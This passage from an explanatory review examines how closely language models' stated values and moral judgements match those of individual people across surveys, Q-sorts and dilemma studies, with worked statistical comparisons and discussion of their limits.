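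Here $a$ is the starting point, which includes any general reluctance to agree, and $b$ is how much the answer changes with the strength of the value. Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.8 for Ruth, while $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 0.4 for the machine. If both answer 4, the strength of the value is 3.75 for Ruth and 5 for the machine, so the same answer can reflect different strengths.

Researchers distinguish three degrees of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same questions go together in each group; for example, the questions about security all reflect one value. Metric invariance also requires $b$ to be the same in each group, and scalar invariance further requires $a$ to be the same. Comparing average levels between groups requires all three.

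People don't always meet these conditions. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that value scores from the World Values Survey lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. They also cite studies from 2008 and 2011 in which Schwartz's shorter portrait questionnaire did better in Europe. These studies concern groups of people, so they don't show that a portrait works the same way for a machine.

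The answers to a values questionnaire may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. One portrait in the questionnaire describes someone who likes to have a good time and spoil themselves. A person who answers "not like me at all" probably gives pleasure a low priority, but a machine may give the same answer only because it has no way to spoil itself. Another portrait describes someone who wants to live in secure surroundings and avoid danger. For a machine, this could refer to its own safety, its users' safety or nothing at all.

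*ValueCompass* has a more avoidable problem, which is that people and models answered different questions. In the 2024 version, people said whether AI assistants should uphold each value in a given situation, whereas the models stated their own inclination towards the value or judged a character who held it. A person could want a medical assistant to care about national security without caring much about it in their own life. The study found that people often endorsed national security and the models largely rejected it, but the different questions could explain part of this gap.

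Testing invariance for a machine is also hard in principle. Researchers normally check whether people who score high on one question about security also score high on the others, which requires many different respondents. A single model that answers the same question 20 times doesn't provide this variety. Researchers could treat a large collection of models as a population, but models from the same family share much of their training, so they are far from independent. It would be more practical to test whether the answers predict choices equally well for people and machines.

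### Which questions to ask, and how much each should count

Even if every question works perfectly, the choice of questions can affect the similarity score. Wightman and colleagues used 47 questions from the European Social Survey. Of these, 21 were Schwartz's portraits, and the rest covered subjects such as trust, climate change and equality between women and men. With the questions that all the models answered, a person's country alone explained at least as much of the variation in similarity scores as 15 social characteristics together. With the portraits alone, country mattered much less for most of the models. The researchers warn that abstract questions alone can make people with opposite practical opinions look equally close to a model.

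Refusals also affect which questions are compared. The main comparison kept a question only if each of the ten models answered it at least once, which excluded eight items, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions. One excluded question was how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Discarding such questions is convenient, but a person and a machine may differ most on them. Counting a refusal as maximum disagreement would unfairly overstate the difference, since people also decline to answer.

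When similarity is averaged over all the questions, subjects with more questions count for more. Suppose the machine's similarity to Ruth is 0.9 on honesty and 0.5 on politics, while Tom's is 0.7 and 0.8. With one question on each subject, Tom is closer to Ruth, averaging 0.75 to the machine's 0.70. With three questions on honesty and one on politics, the machine is closer, at 0.80 to about 0.73, even though nobody's values have changed. Wightman and colleagues corrected for a similar problem in a survey that asked each of three climate questions in three different wordings, by combining the wordings so that each question counted once.

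We can make the weights explicit by multiplying each question's score by a weight $w_q$ and dividing by the sum of the weights:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_q w_q \times \text{score}_q}{\sum_q w_q}$$

No way of setting the weights is neutral, including making them all equal. Ruth could set them herself, so that agreeing with her about what she cares about most would raise a machine's score the most. A regulator might prefer to give extra weight to questions where disagreement could do serious harm, regardless of how important Ruth considered them.

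Trying many sets of weights shows how much the choice matters. For the answers about honesty and politics, changing the weights easily changes the result. For the five ratings of friendship, learning, tradition, health and nature, Tom is no closer to Ruth than the machine is on any question, so no weights could put him ahead on the per-question score. He comes out ahead only with a formula that takes her order of priorities into account.

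## Whose answers do today's systems resemble?

Wightman and colleagues applied their per-question score to each of 50,116 people aged 15 or over, from 29 European countries and Israel, who answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. Besides Schwartz's portraits, the questions cover practical matters, such as whether gay couples should have the same right to adopt children as straight couples. Most earlier studies used the World Values Survey, whose questions and published results have probably been in models' training data for years. The European survey is used less often for such tests, which reduces the risk that models have learned its results in training, but doesn't remove it, because the survey has been running since 2002.

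### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

The researchers asked the models each question 20 times in English, with the same answer scale that people had used and without assigning them a role. A simple program extracted the number from each reply. The researchers checked 127 of the longer replies by hand and found that the program was right for 97.6% of them.

| Model | Average score | Questions with the same answer every time | Refused or invalid replies |
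|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 73% | 21% |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 66% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 77% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 52% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 28% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 49% | 12% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 0.584 | 36% | 11% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning effort | 0.581 | 32% | 10% |
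| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 54% | 5% |

On a five-point question, a score of 0.745 means the model's answer is about 1.3 points away from a respondent's on average, and a score of 0.581 means about 2.1 points. The six models at the bottom of the table gave similar answers to one another, so their low scores are not six independent results. The Claude models differed more among themselves.

The scores cover only the questions that every model answered at least once. For each of the two questions that people skipped most, at least one model also failed to answer in all 20 attempts. About 15% of respondents didn't place themselves on a left-right scale, and 13% didn't say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

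### Which Europeans are closest?

All ten models were closer to some groups than to others, and the pattern was similar enough across models for Wightman and colleagues to average over them. On average, the models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians. The difference between the two was 0.09, a little less than half a point on a five-point question. Other Scandinavian and central European countries ranked near the top, and several Balkan and Baltic countries ranked near the bottom.

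The gaps between social groups were smaller. The widest, 0.051, was between Protestants, who were relatively close to the models, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Muslims scored lowest of any social group, 0.035 below the overall average. More religious people generally scored lower. Scores rose with education, with a noticeable jump between people with a master's degree and people with a doctorate. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable, and people who had been poor as children scored lower than those who had not. Women were closer to the models than men were, but only by about 0.01.

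The results only partly support the guess that models resemble the people who write most of what is on the internet. People who spent the most time online scored above average on similarity, but so did people who spent little or no time online and people living on farms or in the countryside. Age had no consistent effect; some models were closer to the young and others to the old.

Religion may matter mainly because of which questions the survey includes. Several concern gay rights and gender equality, and on these most models either support equality or refuse to answer. Someone with traditional views on marriage will lose points on these questions even if she prioritizes benevolence as much as the model does. Wightman and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it by removing the questions.

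Sweden could be closer than Bulgaria only because more Swedes have degrees or comfortable incomes. To check, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For Opus 4.6, which had the widest spread of country averages, the standard deviation fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. However, the reweighting balanced religious denomination least well, which is also the characteristic with the largest gap, so religion could account for somewhat more of the difference than this suggests.

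### From groups to individuals

To see how well a person's background predicts their similarity score, Wightman and colleagues fitted statistical models to data from most of the respondents and tested them on the rest. Country alone explained from 7% of the variation in scores (for Mistral Large) to 28% (for Opus 4.6). Adding 15 social characteristics raised the range to between 28% and 43%. Even a researcher who knew Ruth's country, education, income, religion and a dozen other facts about her could not predict most of the difference between her score and other people's.

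Country mattered much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models when the researchers used only the portraits. Wightman and colleagues think answers to the practical questions partly reflect a country's politics and media. For example, a woman in Stockholm and a woman in Sofia who both care a great deal about other people's welfare might mark the same portraits as "like me" but disagree about adoption by gay couples, because the issue has a different history in each country. Fischer and Schwartz also argue that people's values vary much more within countries than between them. Portraits should therefore separate countries less than opinions do.

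Opus 4.6 was an exception. Even on the portraits alone, country explained far more of the variation in its scores than social characteristics did. The explanation based on politics and media doesn't account for this result, which the researchers leave for further work.

The models answered in English, while most respondents answered in other languages. Asking in Bulgarian might change a model's answers, but it wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to Bulgarians' own. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with those of people in large surveys. The model's judgements varied with the language, but the variation did not match the differences between countries.

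The form of the answer also affects how similar a model looks. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that four families of smaller models looked less similar to survey respondents when they gave short answers than when they reasoned step by step first. The paper also warns that a model's answers can be close to people's on average but correlate across questions in unusual ways. Like most such comparisons, the European study records only what models say about themselves, which is an imperfect guide to what they do.

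### How well would a model with no opinions do?

Some of the highest scores may be partly due to models avoiding extreme answers. The study's main text lists Mistral Large and Opus 4.7 as models that tend to answer in the middle of the scale, while the appendix lists Mistral Large and Opus 4.6. The appendix also shows that Mistral Large and Opus 4.6 were closer to people who avoided extreme answers, as we would expect of models that avoid them too.

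The researchers report how the score of their imaginary model, which always answers at the midpoint, would vary between social groups, but they don't report its overall score. We can work out the limits of that score from their published formula. On a five-point question, nobody can be more than two points from the middle, so the model can't score below 0.60. The lowest possible score is 0.58 on the six-point portraits and 0.55 on questions with a scale from 0 to 10. It would score this badly only if every respondent chose an extreme answer every time. If people's answers were spread evenly along each scale, it would score about 0.75, which is as high as Opus 4.7, the closest of the ten real models.

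The six lowest-scoring models got between 0.58 and 0.61, so a model with no opinions would almost certainly have beaten them. This may be partly because many of the portraits don't fit a machine. A model that rejects them for that reason will be far from most respondents, whatever it would recommend or refuse in practice. This would also help explain why country mattered less on the portraits for these models, since the score would depend largely on how readily each respondent recognises herself in a portrait. Both suggestions are guesses, and researchers could test them by rewording the portraits to describe an assistant's priorities.

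Where Opus 4.7 chose the middle answer, it may sincerely hold a moderate position, as a person may, or it may have a habit of avoiding commitment. We can't tell which from its score alone.

### Judging other people's behaviour

Questions about other people's conduct avoid one of these problems, because they don't require a model to compare itself with a portrait. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 short scenes, each showing someone doing something that might be wrong. In 2015, Scott Clifford and colleagues had published ratings of the same scenes by a nationally representative sample of Americans.

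The scenes are based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop. It explains moral judgements in terms of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In a scene about fairness, a student copies a classmate's exam answers. In one about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). For most models, Kirgis averaged ten replies to each scene.

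The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people. On average, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The difference was largest for loyalty, especially with OpenAI's models. In earlier American research by Haidt and others, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weighted the foundations more equally, so Kirgis calls the models' pattern a liberal slant. This is broadly consistent with the European result that models' answers are further from those of religious people.

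Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train models to value. For example, the employee who jokes about a bad year may be disloyal, but he is also telling the truth. Ruth might agree with the models here rather than with most of her neighbours. We cannot tell from the experiment, because it compares models only with the average rating for each scene, and a model may be far from the average American but close to millions of individual Americans.

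For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the trend may not have continued. The human ratings are also about ten years older than the models' answers, so some of the difference could reflect changes in American opinion. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, mainly because the samples of questions and replies are small.

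### When people disagree among themselves

An average rating hides how much people disagree. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found that models often reached the same verdict as the majority of human annotators on 500 moral cases. But agreeing with a 95% majority is different from agreeing with a 55% majority, where nearly half of people think the opposite.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied this with dilemmas from an internet forum where people describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the poster asks whether it was wrong not to pay for a brother's graduate school. Because models' training data includes a great deal of this forum, the researchers had a model rewrite 22,451 posts in a neutral style, then dropped every post the model still identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas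 and 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma.

Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The gap between a model and people was the difference in how often they called the act acceptable. For example, if 60% of people and 90% of a model's replies did, the gap was 0.30. OpenAI's models had an average gap of about 0.25 and Anthropic's best about 0.28. Pooling the verdicts of several models reduced the gap to 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a particular age and gender didn't help.

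The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. In the most evenly divided cases, the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models. In many of these cases, they gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". Russo and colleagues conclude that models fail to reproduce the variety of human opinion in the cases where people are most likely to want advice.

This doesn't show that a model is further from people than they are from one another. Ruth would also give the same verdict almost every time if someone asked her about a dilemma 32 times. Suppose 60% of people call an act acceptable. If Ruth agrees with them, her share of "acceptable" verdicts is 100%, and the gap is 0.40. If she disagrees, it is 0.60. In general, if a share $c$ of people are in the majority, the average gap for a person who never changes her mind is

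$$c(1-c) + (1-c)c = 2c(1-c)$$

A typical commenter's average gap from the crowd would be about 0.50 when people are almost evenly divided and 0.10 when 95% agree. The 1,618 dilemmas are spread evenly over five levels of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so the average across all of them would be about 0.34. The ten models' averages range from 0.23 to 0.34, so by this measure they were at least as close to the crowd as a typical commenter. Someone who always sided with the majority would have an average gap of 0.25, about the same as OpenAI's models.

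The measure therefore suits Russo and colleagues' question of whether a model can represent a divided public. To find out whether a model's values are close to Ruth's, we would need her own verdicts on a series of dilemmas, and forum comments are a poor source for those.

People and models also explained their verdicts. The researchers sorted the values in these explanations into 60 groups, and nine of the ten most common were the same for people and models. But the models' top ten made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's top ten. Autonomy made up 22% of the models' mentions, four times its share of people's. Honesty made up 5% of mentions for models and 4% for people.

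Some of this difference is also to be expected, since the study compares a few models with thousands of commenters. Ruth alone would probably mention the same few values repeatedly. The models drew on a wider range of values when the researchers told them which ones to consider, based on what people had written about similar topics. The share of the top ten then fell to 51%, and the average gap in verdicts fell from 0.22 to 0.08.

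The comparison has other limits. Forum users are more willing than most people to discuss private life in public, as Russo and colleagues note. The people read the original posts, while the models read the rewritten versions, and the rewriting could have made some acts look better or worse.

### The missing comparison between people

No published study appears to have measured both how close models are to individual people and how close those people are to one another on the same questions about values. Without both measurements, we can't calculate the human baseline for any current model, but a few studies come close to providing them.

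Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, compared models with individuals, using 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various acts are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's answers were closer to the group's average than those of any of the 555 people, and GPT-5's were closer than those of 97.8% of them. But the researchers had asked the models to predict the average, while the people gave their own ratings. In Stevenson's terms, the models had accurate beliefs about people's attitudes, but the result doesn't show what attitudes the models themselves had. The models also made some odd errors, such as GPT-4.5's prediction that reading in church would get an average rating of 2.7 out of 9, when the actual average was 6.4.

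*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tests whether four models can predict a particular person's survey answers. A simple method that used only demographic information was right 58.9% of the time on an American survey. None of the models did better, and all of them did much worse on questions from the World Values Survey. The answers of people like Ruth may therefore be a better guide to what she thinks than a model's prediction. This again concerns what models can predict rather than what they would answer for themselves.

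In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared which sentences readers and models thought were worth picking out of a document. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model chose 14. Two readers had 4.1 of these in common, and two models had 8.7. After correcting for the position and length of the sentences, the researchers found that more capable models agreed better with readers, up to about the level at which two readers agree with each other, and then stopped improving. Agreement between models kept rising. Whether values follow the same pattern is unknown, but a study of values should make the same kind of comparison.

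The closest attempt to do this with values is by Zhang and colleagues, who also compared their models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They report that the average distance between people was 0.527. Leading closed models (those whose developers keep the trained network private) were 0.984 from the average person, and open models were 0.752 away. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.608, GPT-5 at 0.974 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505. A few models were closer than 0.527, including a small Hunyuan model at 0.410.

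One of these figures is the distance between two people, and the others are distances from an average. A person is usually closer to the average than to another person, so the comparison should favour the models, yet most of them still came out further away. This suggests that most of the models are unusual by human standards, but some of the distance may come from the test conditions. The models answered in invented situations, many of them stressful, while the people answered an ordinary survey. Stimulation, the value that many of the models ranked highest, was also among the values that these situations affected most.

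The European study allows a firmer conclusion about some models, even without a separate measurement of people, because the average score between two people chosen at random can't be lower than about 0.58 over all the questions in the main comparison. The average is lowest when half the population chooses one end of the scale and half chooses the other. Half of all pairs then agree completely and the rest are as far apart as possible, which gives an average score of 0.60 on a five-point question, 0.58 on the portraits and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 10.

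GPT-5.5 and both versions of Mistral Medium scored almost exactly that. They would be as close to the average respondent as another respondent is only if Europeans were split between the two extremes on nearly every question. If people's answers were spread evenly along each scale, two people would score about 0.67 on average, which is higher than any of the six lowest-scoring models. Real answers probably cluster more than this, and people in the same country probably agree more than people in different ones, so Ruth's neighbours are likely to be closer to her still. The six models' stated answers to these questions are therefore very probably further from a typical European's than other Europeans' answers are.

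The three Claude models and Mistral Large scored between 0.70 and 0.75, and for them the comparison could have either result. Researchers could settle it without new interviews. The survey's 50,116 respondents form more than 1.2 billion pairs, and researchers could score a large sample of these with the same formula, then count for each respondent how many others are closer than each model. They should include the imaginary model that always answers in the middle, since it might be closer to most people than their own neighbours are.

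## Do similar answers rest on similar priorities and reasons?

Machidon asked people and models for reasons as well as verdicts. The 500 cases came from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral test questions, and covered everyday wrongs, duties and excuses, fairness, welfare and character. Three of five annotators judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88.3 to 88.9% of cases. The annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time, but the similarity of these figures does not by itself show that the models agreed with the annotators as well as another person would.

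But the first figure compares a model with a majority, while the second compares one person with another. Each verdict was a choice between two answers, and when three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. If all three annotators gave a usable verdict on every case, they must have been unanimous on about 82% of cases and split on 18%:

$$0.82 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.18 = 0.88$$

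Each annotator then sided with the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote counted toward it. A fair comparison would use how often a model agreed with a single annotator. For the best-matching model, the published figures imply a rate between 83% and 90%. The rate is 83% if the model sided with the majority in every split case, and 90% if it departed from the majority only in split cases. The model could therefore have agreed with a typical annotator slightly less often than the other annotators did, or slightly more often.

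### How far do the reasons overlap?

For three of the five kinds of case, people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. Where they could choose several principles, Machidon divided the number that both respondents chose by the number that at least one chose. If Ruth says a lie was wrong because it was harmful and untruthful, and Tom says it was harmful and disrespectful, they share one principle out of three, so their overlap is 0.33. Where they could choose only one answer, Machidon measured how often two answers agreed.

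| Reasons compared | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles in cases about duties (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason in cases about fairness (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

We therefore have a rough comparison between people for reasons, but not for values. People's reasons overlapped so little that an overlap of 0.350 between a person and a model isn't alarming in itself. It should be judged by how far it falls short of the overlap between two people, and that shortfall ranges from 0.03 to about 0.10. The last column pools all seven models in the study, including four smaller ones, so it may understate how close the leading models came. On the other hand, the annotators share a Central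 European background and may resemble one another more than they would resemble Ruth.

People and models differed most over excuses. In one case, someone is reminded to pay cash at a toll booth and says he doesn't have to because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people most often answered "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models may have judged the whole situation when the question was only about the excuse. The difference may therefore not be one of values, since an annotator who calls the excuse irrelevant presumably doesn't approve of stealing cars.

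The choice of principles is harder to explain as a misreading. In cases about duties, people chose promise-keeping more often than any other principle (27% of their choices). Models chose it much less often and put more weight on harm, respect and justice. In everyday cases, people chose promise-keeping and truthfulness more often than the leading models did, while the models chose respect more often (26% of choices, compared with 18% for people). So a model could agree with Ruth that a lie was wrong but object mainly to the disrespect, when she is bothered by the deceit.

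Agreement on verdicts was also a poor guide to agreement on reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from people's than Claude's was. Machidon warns that these are only the reasons the models expressed, and that something else may have produced the verdicts.

### Sorting 140 principles

The reason someone picks for one verdict doesn't show how much they would give up for it. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared whole sets of priorities in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* using a Q-sort, a technique from psychology in which people arrange statements in a fixed pattern and so can't rate everything as important. Their 140 statements included "Breaking a promise for personal advantage is a serious moral failure" and a claim that people who take bold risks to build businesses deserve moral credit.

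Thirty-five people sorted the 140 statements into nine columns, from +4 for the principles most worth prioritising to −4 for the least. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with 8 at each end, then 12, 16 and 20 towards the middle, and 28 in the middle column. Twelve models from four families ranked all the statements from first to last, and a program divided each ranking into the same nine columns. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two randomness settings, giving 240 sorts in total.

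The fixed columns force people to make trade-offs, but they can also exaggerate people's disagreement with a statement. Most of the statements would be acceptable to many people, yet everyone had to put eight of them in a column labelled "extremely unacceptable". In one group's typical sort, these eight include the claim that a society is failing morally if it tolerates widespread homelessness and hunger. The participants may have had nothing against this claim and simply run out of room in the higher columns.

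To find the groups, Zheng and colleagues correlated every participant's sort with every other participant's and looked for people who had sorted alike. They identified three viewpoints, which they called Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5), and constructed a typical sort for each, which gave every statement one score per viewpoint. If we treat these three scores as coordinates, each statement is a point in space, and two statements are close together if all three viewpoints rank them similarly. The study uses this arrangement of points to represent human value structure, the way values are ordered and related.

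For each model, the researchers made a similar arrangement from the main ways in which its ten sorts differed from one another. They then compared it with the human arrangement using two measures:

- Procrustes similarity rotates one set of points until it fits the other as closely as possible, then correlates the coordinates.
- The rank correlation uses the distances between all 9,730 pairs of statements. It is high if the pairs that are far apart in one arrangement are also far apart in the other.

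A perfect match scores 1 on either measure. Because the rotation is chosen to give the best fit, two unrelated sets of 140 points in three dimensions would typically get a Procrustes score of about 0.1 rather than 0.

| Model family | Procrustes similarity | Rank correlation | Tests without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.16 to 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 to 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.18 | 0 of 6 |
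| Gemini | 0.04 to 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.06 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen | 0.14 to 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 4 of 6 |

Even the best scores, from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1, were low, and the Gemini models did about as well as chance. Newer models weren't reliably closer to people. GPT-3.5-Turbo, by far the oldest of the three GPT models, scored higher than GPT-5.2.

These results don't necessarily mean that the models' priorities are unlike people's, because the human arrangement reflects how people differ from one another, while a model's reflects how its own answers change between attempts. The two smaller Qwen models produced the same ranking every time, so there was no variation to analyse and they received no score. A model that reproduced Ruth's sort exactly in all ten attempts would receive no score for the same reason.

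Zheng and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that is more useful here. They correlated each model's average ranking with the typical sort of the human viewpoint it most resembled. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities among these statements did not closely match those of any of the three groups. The human baseline would be how closely each person's sort matches the nearest viewpoint when that viewpoint is constructed without their sort. Zheng and colleagues could calculate this from the sorts they already have.

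### Wording, and what 35 people can show

The researchers also tested whether rewording the instructions changed GPT-5.1's ranking. They ran each wording three times and averaged the results. The average rankings for different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at the other. Even sorts under the same wording correlated at only about 0.47, but averaging three sorts removes much of this noise. Two averages should therefore correlate at about 0.7 if the wording makes no difference, so most of the drop seems to come from the wording. If rephrasing the instructions changes a model's priorities this much, it is unclear which of its rankings we should compare with Ruth's. Each person sorted the statements under one wording only, so we don't know how stable their rankings would have been.

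Thirty-five is a normal sample size for a Q-sort, which aims to discover viewpoints rather than count how many people hold them. To check that no single participant was responsible for a viewpoint, Zheng and colleagues repeated the analysis 35 times, leaving out a different person each time. The new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.997 on average for Empathic Protection, 0.981 for Civic Decency and 0.950 for Liberty & Accountability. Liberty & Accountability is the least secure because it rests on five people, and leaving out one particular person lowered its correlation to 0.751.

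This check shows that the viewpoints are stable within the sample, but another 35 people might have produced different ones. The researchers recruited participants through personal networks, and although the participants lived in 22 countries, 31 of the 35 were under 35 years old. The sample can therefore support the claim that there are at least three ways of ordering these statements. It can't show that 63% of people in general favour Empathic Protection, or that there is no fourth viewpoint in groups such as retired farmers.

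The choice of statements also limits the study. Of the 140 statements, 42 concern justice and the welfare of people in general. Only one is mainly about pleasure, and none is mainly about excitement, wealth or humility. A person or a machine could therefore hardly use the sort to express that a comfortable and exciting life matters most.

### The value or what came with it?

Two explanations can fit all of a person's past choices but predict different future ones. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built an experiment around this problem in *Deep Value Benchmark*. In one example, a user keeps choosing legal software that avoids harming people over software that corrects its past mistakes. The software that avoids harm also adapts to its user, while the other always behaves the same way. From these choices alone, we can't tell whether the user cares about preventing harm or just likes adaptable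 software.

The researchers then swapped the features. In the test question, one program avoids harm but doesn't adapt, while the other adapts and corrects mistakes. A model that attributes the user's earlier choices to the value, avoiding harm, will predict that the user picks the first program, and a model that attributes them to the surface feature, adaptability, will predict the second. The researchers had selected surface features that crowdworkers rated as shallow and in which neither alternative was clearly better.

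Nine models, the newest from April 2025, predicted the choice that fitted the value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Showing the models forty earlier choices instead of five made almost no difference, and the larger models did slightly worse overall than the smaller ones. Reasoning step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because the models focused on the surface features. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%.

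Nothing in the earlier choices ruled out the surface explanation, and a user might really care more about adaptable software than about either value. The low rate shows that the models favoured the surface explanation when both fitted. With the explicit instruction, that explanation was no longer reasonable, but the rate still stayed well below 50%. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the models had trouble working out which value lay behind the choices, because the models did well on a related task when told the values. People got 91% right on a similar task, but they too had been told what the user valued, so we can't tell whether Ruth's sister would have been better than the models at inferring values from choices alone.

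The rate was 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism, but much lower for self-improvement and fidelity. Ashkinaze and colleagues compare fidelity to honesty, so the models were especially likely to overlook the kind of value that matters most to Ruth.

The experiment tests what a model infers about someone else's values, not what the model values. It is still relevant to the model's own dispositions because developers train models on people's choices between answers, and those choices can be ambiguous in the same way. If raters prefer honest answers that also sound polite, training could reward honesty, politeness or both. Ashkinaze and colleagues put examples in the models' instructions rather than retraining them, so the experiment doesn't show whether training leads to the same mistake.

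### Changing one detail

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tests whether models' verdicts shift with the details of a case as people's do. The study changed one detail at a time in 302 dilemmas in which someone could achieve something good by breaking a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent further deaths and crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your own family.

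The researchers tested 22 models, and almost all became more willing to break the rule when these details were added, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each participant only one version of each. People also became more willing to break the rule, but not for quite the same reasons. On average, their willingness rose by 12 points when the person helped was close to them, 11 points after a vivid description of suffering, and 8 points when the benefits were spelled out. For most models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

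Sauter and Schirmer classified people's and models' verdicts on the original dilemmas as favouring the rule, favouring breaking it or divided. GPT-4o-mini fell into the same category as people in 13 of the 20 dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 10, and OpenHermes, a small open model, in only 7. But the emotional details that changed people's verdicts most also tended to change OpenHermes's most, with a correlation of 0.61 across the dilemmas, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For details about relationships, Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation was 0.09. GPT-4o-mini was therefore the most human-like of the three on the original dilemmas, but OpenHermes responded more like people when the suffering became vivid.

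The average shifts are fairly reliable, but the correlations are much less so. Only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so we would expect the measured shift for a single dilemma to be off by about 12 points by chance, roughly as much as the shifts varied between dilemmas. A second group of 132 people might therefore have matched the first poorly too. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 before we can confidently distinguish it from zero, and most of the reported ones don't. The participants were mostly young Europeans, and the researchers asked them to follow their first intuition.

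Sauter and Schirmer have good evidence that, on average, people and models respond most strongly to different details, but weaker evidence about which model is most like people in this respect. A comparison between a model and Ruth should vary such details. The model might agree with her that the uncle should hear the truth, then change its answer when told that he is a close relative of the person asking, even though that wouldn't change hers.

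### Two meanings of "human-like values"

People who rate power highly tend to rate universalism and benevolence lower, as Schwartz's circular model of values predicts. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested whether language models reproduce such relations between values. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of Schwartz's ten basic values, such as power, and then gave them his 40-item portrait questionnaire. They asked each model every question 100 times under each instruction.

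The researchers then treated a model's answers as if they came from a population of different people. They calculated how strongly each pair of values went together and mapped the values so that closely related ones were near each other. All seven models' maps resembled Schwartz's circle. When they fitted these maps to one based on human studies, again using a Procrustes method, the similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

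The highest similarity usually came from populations that imitated human ones. In the research that Yehudai and colleagues relied on, up to 53% of people had no single dominant value. For this group, the most successful method let the model answer without any instruction about values. For everyone else, it used the ten instructions in proportion to how often each value is dominant among them.

Part of this result was predictable, because the instructions described each value in Schwartz's terms and the questionnaire then asked about portraits based on the same theory. But the models also reproduced some of the links between values and behaviour, such as how people's values relate to giving to charity. Averaged over five questionnaires, the pattern of these links had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.68 with the human pattern, depending on the model. The match was much better for some behaviours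 than for others, and one small Llama model showed no match at all on a questionnaire about helping and sharing.

These high scores are compatible with the low ones from the Q-sort study because Yehudai and colleagues told the models to play people with different values, whereas the models' answers in the Q-sort study varied only through randomness. A model can evidently reproduce how human values relate to one another when it plays a range of characters, but the small changes in its answers when it isn't playing anyone may not follow the same pattern.

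Neither finding shows whether a machine holds a particular person's values. A correlation between two values describes how they vary together across a population, and doesn't depend on how highly people rate either one. Suppose everyone in a town came to rate power two points higher and benevolence two points lower. Their priorities would be very different, but every correlation would stay the same, and so would any map based on them. Ruth is one person, so she has a score for benevolence and a score for power but no correlation between them.

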